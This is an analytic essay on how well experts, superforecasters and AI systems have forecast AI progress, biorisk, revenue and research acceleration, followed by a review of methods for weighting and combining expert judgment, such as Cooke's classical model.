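*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI progress through 2025 and 2026 and the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, measured the pace of progress by dividing the actual change in each quantity by the predicted change. A pace of 100% would mean that events were exactly on schedule.

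They estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so twelve months of predicted progress took about eighteen. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%, or sixteen months. Some measures lagged much further behind. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

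The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions and got 58% to 66%. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. Their original graph of the length of coding tasks also contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the line on that graph but 104% as fast as a central version of the model behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo adopted the lower overall figure even though a higher one would have made their predictions look better, which makes their grading more credible than most self-assessments.

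*AI 2027* was also meant to describe the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and the dates in such a scenario can be earlier than the dates by which they thought the same events had a 50% chance of happening. Even so, a reader who took the scenario literally and lengthened every interval by half would have been closer to the truth on many measures than one who relied on the expert panel.

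Company leaders have often been too early as well. The small tracking site AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one, an olympiad gold medal by 2025, came true. In the four that failed, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

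Five predictions chosen because they were attention-grabbing are weak evidence about leaders in general, and the site marks a forecast that is months late the same as one that is decades late. Todd judges that leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. He thinks someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. Todd proposed this loose rule after the event, and it cannot yet be used to judge the leaders' largest claims. Murphy and colleagues report that heads of leading AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, dates that most of the panel rejected.

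### Why were most forecasts too low?

Todd blames part of his error on AI progress speeding up in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast a pace about halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued.

The error from such a compromise grows quickly when something doubles at regular intervals. Suppose AI could do one-hour tasks, and that length had doubled every seven months for years but every four months recently. After another year, AI could do 3.3-hour tasks at the old pace and 8-hour tasks at the new one. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 5.5 months expects 4.5 hours, a little over half of what the new pace would produce. Expecting a return to the long-run trend is often sensible, and the wind experts of 2020 did the same after costs had fallen unusually fast for five years. It was a mistake for AI in 2025,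 though that is much easier to see now.

Percentage scores can also mislead. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%, though it looks trivial by comparison. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that steady progress can produce both rises in the same amount of time. Scores have to level off near the top, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve.

The choice of curve can change a forecast considerably. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% at the end of November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores gives about 67% by the end of September 2026. An S-shaped curve assumes instead that the odds of a correct answer grow at a steady rate. Those odds rose from 1:49 to about 2:3, a factor of 34 in thirteen months, and the same rate gives 89% by September. The actual score was 94%. The S-shaped curve came closer, but drawing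 one through two points is hardly a tested method. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey used the same reasoning to predict that scores on SWE-bench Verified would climb quickly to around 90%, which was too high.

The many misses also amount to far fewer independent errors, because scores on different AI tests tend to rise together. Counting them as independent can easily distort a comparison between forecasters. In the tournament, domain experts gave each of the four AI results a probability two to four times as high as superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the domain experts by a factor of about 65. If all four came from a single surprise, the evidence would favour them by a factor of only two to four, which is far too little to establish that they understand AI better.

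Alexander thinks AI is unusually hard to forecast. He calls it a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields seem to fail there every year. He adds that some experts see no problem at all, and there is a good case for their view. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see an outcome they gave a 10% chance, and when questions are closely related, several such outcomes tend to occur together. Experts on solar power were also too pessimistic for a decade, so this pattern is not unique to AI.

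Simply extrapolating steady trends would also have avoided many of the errors. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who predicted AI capabilities well did so largely by taking steady exponential trends seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Similarly, in energy, forecasts based on Wright's law were more accurate than those of experts who overrode it. However, Nardo's examples are people already known for having been right, and others who relied just as much on extrapolation but were wrong may have been forgotten.

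The defence is weaker at explaining why forecasters repeatedly guessed too low. They did so in Steinhardt's contest, then in the 2022 tournament, then on the expert panel, and again in the summer of 2026, though each time they could have learned from the earlier misses. A single piece of bad luck cannot account for that. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. But he could not have used trends in benchmark scores to predict when a model would prove the Riemann hypothesis, because until 2026 AI had solved no problems of that kind.

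Forecasters who underestimated AI progress for years may now be overestimating it. In autumn 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the group relied on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which does not show that the resulting systems will master all other fields. Progress in those fields may depend on data that researchers can gather only slowly.

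## How well have experts predicted AI's effects and dangers?

A benchmark score depends almost entirely on the AI model and the set of problems. Experts who forecast a model's effect on the world also have to judge whether people will use it for the purpose in question, and how companies, governments and the public will respond.

Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to help with some dangerous task by a certain year, a 50% chance that someone will then try to misuse it, and a 50% chance that safeguards will fail. The resulting chance of harm is 12.5%. If each figure should have been 70%, the true risk is 34%, so three moderate errors have made the estimate nearly three times too low. Errors can also cancel out. An expert who gives the capability only a 25% chance, but is certain that someone will try to misuse it, also arrives at 12.5% if the chance that safeguards will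 fail stays at 50%.

People who forecast AI's effects also have less data to work from. AI companies publish benchmark scores with almost every new model, but a careful trial of an effect can take a team more than a year. Epoch AI thinks this probably helps explain why respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted real-world effects less accurately than benchmark scores.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

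Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. More than half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various capabilities.

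In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the biosecurity risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to do so only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

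Experts also thought precautions would matter about as much as AI's capability. If AI gave half of all non-experts the skill to make a flu virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With safeguards on AI models and screening by companies that sell genetic material, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Oddly, the 1.25% is lower than the 1.5% they gave for a good test result, even though a skill that millions of people have should be more alarming than a test score. The difference may be chance, since the panel was small, but it suggests these figures are rough.

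It will be very hard to find out which figure was right. A year without such an epidemic is 99.7% likely if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% likely if it is 1.5%, so the absence of one in 2028 would be very weak evidence for the lower figure.

The conditional forecasts implied that the median estimate would rise to about 1.5% once o3 had passed the test. But when the institute asked 77 people later in 2025 about a similar event in 2028, the median was again 0.3%. The second panel was different and had a higher proportion of superforecasters, but superforecasters and experts had given similar answers in the first study. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the answers. Experts may therefore have overstated how much a test result would affect their view of the danger.

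### How much did AI help beginners in a laboratory?

The 77 people also forecast the results of a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks related to making viruses. Half were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the results with the forecasts.

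| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the median forecast, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million, so the forecast was clearly too high.

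The trial gives much weaker evidence about AI's proportional benefit, because so few people succeeded in either group. The median forecasts imply a ratio of about 2.3 between the two groups' success rates, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also compatible with no benefit.

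The virologists gave the least accurate forecasts of the success rates, but their numbers imply a ratio of 1.3, close to the pooled estimate. They may have judged reasonably well what AI would add while badly misjudging how hard their own work is for a beginner. With only 17 virologists, however, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts had also expected more than superforecasters did.

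Experts expected AI to match virologists on a test years later than it did, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

One reason for the gap is that the participants did not always use the models well. Someone who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what was going wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that mistakes in the models' advice also partly explain the low success rate. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the result may already be out of date.

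Forecasters gave the trial only modest weight. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This implies very slow improvement. If people now use the better models effectively, these forecasts could be too low by as much as the earlier ones were too high.

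### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The AI Digest survey, which produced fairly accurate forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025, also included questions about AI's effects. Some were about OpenAI's own risk ratings, which at the time were low, medium, high and critical.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI raise its cybersecurity risk to medium? | Low | 60% | Yes |
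| Will it raise the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to high? | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| Will it raise the risk from AI acting autonomously to medium? | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

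The average Brier score for the three risk ratings is 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could score that question.

The forecast for weapons was the least accurate. According to Epoch AI, many respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, and were wrong. The laboratory trial makes this conclusion less certain, because it found no significant benefit for beginners who used mid-2025 models. OpenAI's later models may have been more helpful. But respondents were predicting what OpenAI would announce, and a company can raise a rating as a precaution before anyone has measured the danger, so they could have judged the danger correctly and still got the answer wrong.

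The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. It put the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 at $4.7 billion, when it was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than they expected. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (current revenue converted to a yearly rate) with total revenue for the year, but Epoch AI found little sign of this in their explanations.

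Later revenue forecasts were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* was too early on many measures, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

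By contrast, respondents overestimated the growth in public concern, expecting it to increase about fivefold when it increased by about half. As a group, they were unusually worried about AI and may have expected other people to come to share their concern. Some of those with the highest forecasts thought that job losses would alarm the public in 2025, but this did not happen. Most of the forecasters Todd discusses correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by October 2026. This is only weak evidence of skill, since a forecast of no change would have been just as accurate.

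### Does AI make software developers faster?

In a small trial that METR ran in early 2025, AI slowed experienced software developers down, although experts had predicted it would speed them up. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, AI researchers predicted 38%, and the developers themselves predicted 24%. The developers took 19% longer with AI.

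After the trial, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so asking people whether a tool helps them may be a poor way to check a forecast. But they were working on large projects they already knew very well, where AI could help least, so the result may not apply to other programmers.

METR (2026) has since collected new data and concluded that AI probably sped up developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it could not reliably measure by how much. Many developers were no longer willing to work without AI, and some kept the tasks for which they most wanted it out of the study. Both problems tend to make a trial underestimate the benefit. The original forecasts of a large speed-up may therefore have been wrong mainly about timing.

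### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI that speeds up AI research may lead to better models sooner, and these could speed up the research further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the superforecasters gave a median of 8%.

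The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The condition would be met if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much progress had sped up at Anthropic, after its staff spent eleven weeks there interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80%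 of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

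The pilot and the assessment measure related things, but they differ in several ways.

| | Pilot survey (2025) | METR's assessment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Effective compute | An index of benchmark scores |
| Whose progress | AI in general | Anthropic |
| Earlier period for comparison | 2018 to 2024 | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Length of the faster period | Two years | One year |
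| Size of the acceleration | At least threefold (forecast) | About twofold (estimate) |

Most of these differences make the pilot's condition harder to meet. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. And if both studies had used the same measure and the same earlier period, a year at twice the old pace would have to be followed by a year at four times the old pace for the two years to average three times. The choice of earlier period has the opposite effect, because AI progress had already sped up in 2024, so twice the pace of 2024 and 2025 may be more than twice the pace of the years before.

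The pilot's forecasts are therefore still unresolved. METR's estimate makes a threefold acceleration look more likely than it did in 2025, which so far favours the experts' forecast of a 20% chance over the superforecasters' 8%.

"Acceleration" can also refer to different quantities, such as how fast researchers work or how fast AI improves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Suppose that better methods and extra computing power normally each supply half of the growth in effective compute. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a simple model where computing power matters as much as their labour,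 they would have to work nine times as fast. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, partly because good ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But such reports deserve little weight on their own, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. A company may also underestimate its existing models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

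The experts and superforecasters in the pilot disagreed most about how faster research would affect the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when METR told both groups to assume that research would speed up threefold or tenfold, because the superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such events.

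### Which effects did experts get wrong?

Experts and other forecasters overestimated how much AI would help laboratory beginners and experienced developers in 2025, and how much it would worry the public. They underestimated AI companies' revenue and the risk rating OpenAI would give its models for weapons. They also somewhat underestimated AI use at work. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

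One possible explanation is that forecasters overestimated how much each use of AI would help and underestimated how much the number of people and companies paying for it would grow. Both errors could happen together because customers pay for what they believe a tool does, and the developers in METR's trial believed that AI was saving them time when it was not. The models also improved during 2025, so customers at the end of the year were buying better tools than the ones in either trial.

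This explanation rests on about half a dozen outcomes, nearly all from 2025. The revenue forecasts cover mostly the same companies over overlapping periods, so they amount to little more than one error. Each of the two trials tested one group of people with models that companies soon replaced. None of these outcomes is a catastrophe or a near miss, so they cannot show whether experts' estimates of the worst dangers are too high or too low.

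## Which methods of collecting expert judgment make it more accurate?

Experts on the same panel can differ greatly in accuracy, and an analyst who knew beforehand which ones were accurate could rely mainly on them. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a method for identifying those experts, called the classical model. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred panels, on subjects from nuclear safety to the volcano on Montserrat.

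### How the classical model works

Experts answer two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered, such as what a new reactor will cost. Calibration questions come from the same field, but the analyst already knows the answers or soon will, and the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value (their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles).

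The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst works out the actual proportions, s, and measures how far they are from p:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The result, I, is zero if the proportions match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. For a perfectly calibrated expert who answers N independent questions, 2N·I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a variable with this distribution exceeds the expert's 2N·I, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance alone.

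Suppose an expert answers ten calibration questions, and the four intervals contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true answers. Then I = 0.4 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.6 ln(0.30/0.45) = 0.311, so 2N·I is 6.2 and the accuracy score is 0.10. The table compares this with other results.

| True answers in each interval | Misses by the 90% ranges | 2N·I | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
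| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 4, 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

With so few questions, the scores are only approximate. An exact count of the possible outcomes gives about 0.06 instead of 0.10 for the expert with four misses. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but most panels contain such differences.

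An expert whose ranges are wide enough to contain every true answer still scores 0.55 for calibration, so the model also measures how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information score for that question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of this extended interval that the expert's interval i takes up. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has an information score of 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

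An expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their average information score, or zero if their accuracy score is below a cut-off. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands or millions, so accuracy affects the weight far more. If the expert with four misses has an information score of 0.55 and the expert with seven misses has 1.15, the first still gets almost 500 times the weight of the second. The analyst usually chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

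Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage invasive species have done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, for example about the weight of fish landed in 2006, before government agencies had released the figures. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about two in a billion, and the expert with the highest information score had the lowest accuracy. Only two experts received any weight in the combined forecast, which scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine. The two methods gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

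### Does the weighting help?

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that most experts were poorly calibrated. Only 87 of the 320 experts (27%) had an accuracy score above 0.05, a threshold that about 95% of well-calibrated experts would exceed. About a third scored below 0.0001.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in the same 33 studies. Performance weighting had the better combined score (accuracy multiplied by information) on the calibration questions in 32 of them. This is a weak test, because the same questions were used to set the weights. A proper test would use the target questions, but none of the studies had answers to those.

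Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

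Performance weighting beat equal weighting by giving narrower ranges. Its average accuracy score in the 49 studies was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated expert. In the 33 earlier studies, its information score was about double that of equal weighting, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. The narrower ranges are an improvement if they are nearly as well calibrated, but the test is not very good at checking this. In a study with ten calibration questions, each split into training and test questions leaves only two for testing. Ranges that miss every time can have an accuracy score below one in a trillion on ten questions, but no lower than about 0.007 on two. The test therefore penalises overconfidence much less than the method itself does.

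Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to performance weighting. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. This objection is sound, and a larger analysis that used every possible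 split of the questions found that performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 mostly older studies. On balance the evidence supports performance weighting, though much of it comes from the method's inventor.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times and recalculated the scores. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in about 2 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, although the researchers estimate that this may not be true in about a fifth of panels.

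The weight given to a particular expert can still be unstable. In a study that asked 20 experts about ice sheets, eight received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which questions the analyst used.

### Calibration questions are about things that exist

A more basic problem is that calibration questions have to be about things that exist or soon will. Testing the experts' weights on other calibration questions therefore cannot show whether those weights work for questions about a technology that nobody has built.

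The wind experts surveyed in 2015 were much better at predicting the size of turbines than the cost of electricity. Calibration questions about turbine size would have made them look reliable even though their cost forecasts were badly wrong. Giving some experts more weight than others also can't correct an error that the whole panel shares, and most forecasters of solar and wind costs shared one.

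Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because the answers do not predict how well experts will do in their own field. Similarly, accuracy on questions about existing reactors may not predict accuracy about a new kind. But the habit of giving ranges that are far too narrow probably does carry over to some extent, so calibration questions may be more useful for identifying badly overconfident experts than for finding the one or two who should decide the answer. Analysts can also choose questions about changes in the next few months, such as the price of a component, which at least require the experts to forecast.

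### Averaging

The simplest way to improve a panel's forecast is to average its members' answers. For probabilities, the gain can be measured with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. The score of the average forecast equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two people give an event 60% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance, since each forecast is 0.15 from the average and 0.15 squared is 0.0225.

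The average of several forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the forecasters' mean score. Averaging helps most when forecasters disagree, and it doesn't help when they all give the same wrong answer. For the cancer specialists who forecast clinical trials, averaging improved the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.25. That gain of 0.04 implies that individual forecasts typically differed from the average by about 20 percentage points.

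When experts give ranges, averaging their probability distributions works better than averaging the end points. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the end points gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions puts about half the probability near each expert's range, which preserves their disagreement. Colson and Cooke found that, with equal weights, averaging the end points produced an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while averaging the distributions almost never did.

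The way experts' judgments are averaged also affects the middle estimate. Cooke and colleagues report a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave 533, while averaging their full probability distributions gave a middle estimate close to 200.

Over 570 such questions, the typical error from averaging the experts' middle estimates was 1.46 times as large as the error from averaging their distributions equally, and 1.65 times as large as the error from weighting the distributions by performance. The second ratio means that performance weighting reduced the error by 39%, although Cooke and colleagues call it a 65% reduction. Equal weighting reduced the error by 32%. Most of the gain thus comes from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions, which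 requires no calibration questions. The extra gain from performance weighting is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

Adding people to an average helps only if they are reasonably good forecasters. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems compete with a team of ten professional forecasters, and a score of zero means a tie with the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the average of the ten best AI systems scored −0.26, while the average of all 274 scored −12.08.

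### Discussion and reference classes

There is less evidence that discussion between rounds helps. If discussion only moved everyone to the group's average, the individual forecasts would improve but the average would stay the same. The combined forecast gets better only if some members have facts or arguments that the others lack. Hit rates for Delphi panels cover only the final answers, so testing whether discussion improves the combined forecast would require scoring the same experts' first answers as well. GSK could make this comparison, because its drug panels write down private estimates before they talk.

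Colson and Cooke warn that group methods can fail to overcome "troublesome group dynamics". For example, a junior engineer may defer to a famous one despite knowing more about the part in question. Contact with an interviewer may still help. Experts in a large set of World Health Organization panels took part remotely and did worse than experts in the 33 studies, nearly all of whom took part in person. The panels differed in other ways too, so the remote format may not be the cause.

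Using the base rate from a reference class has produced some of the largest measured gains in accuracy. For forecasts of when clinical trials would close, it would have cut the investigators' Brier score from 0.52 to 0.14. For forecasts of positive results, the base rate would have been no more accurate than the investigators, but lowering all their forecasts by the same amount would have been more accurate than either. The researchers could calculate that correction only afterwards, but it suggests using the base rate to set the average forecast and experts to judge which cases are better or worse than average.

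Choosing the reference class is the hard part for a new technology, as it was for new rockets. A panel could easily spend more effort on its estimates than on this choice.

### Choosing people by their record

Analysts could also choose people who have forecast well before. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a tournament on world politics and report growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait. People with accurate records tended to stay accurate, and scores on intelligence tests taken beforehand also predicted accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, selected its superforecasters from the top 2% of several thousand volunteers. They were reportedly about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

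Reputation is a much poorer guide to accuracy. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts rated each other. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records, but not accuracy. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them can also produce very inaccurate combined forecasts.

However, people who forecast politics well may not forecast technology as well. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts overall but further off on every AI result, and practised forecasters did no better than specialists on questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Measuring a forecaster's accuracy reliably may also require months of waiting or more than 100 questions that will soon have answers (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023).

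### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

If a question will have no answer for decades, organisers can score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. For example, if the panel's median probability that fusion will supply electricity by 2050 is 30%, someone who predicted a median of 32% scores better than someone who predicted 60%. Organisers can calculate these scores the same day. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, such scores identify good forecasters almost as well as scores based on actual outcomes do.

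Scoring people on how well they predict their group's answer works if the group is fairly accurate, since anyone who can predict that answer can also produce a fairly accurate forecast. If the whole group is wrong, the method rewards people for knowing the common mistake. In 2022, someone who correctly expected rapid progress in AI could still have scored well by predicting that others did not expect it, but the score would not have reflected that person's better judgment.

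Questions about other people's answers are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23% of panellists, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

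The share of panellists expected to call progress rapid is different from the probability that most of them will. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panellist calls it rapid, and that otherwise none will. Both expect 23% on average, so they could give the same answer, even though the first sees no chance that most panellists will choose "rapid". After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now also says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The panel's later question about artificial general intelligence avoids this problem by asking for the probability that most panellists will agree that it exists.

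### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems make collecting forecasts much cheaper because they can answer hundreds of questions in a day. The best ones now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best human forecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters still led on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

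The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this test in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, raises another objection in *Not So Fast*: systems may do well by copying prediction market prices. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it.

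The Metaculus tournaments are better protected against copying, because the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best systems together scored −20.03 against the professionals. Metaculus reports that the score was −1.25 over 99 questions by spring 2026. In the summer it was −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

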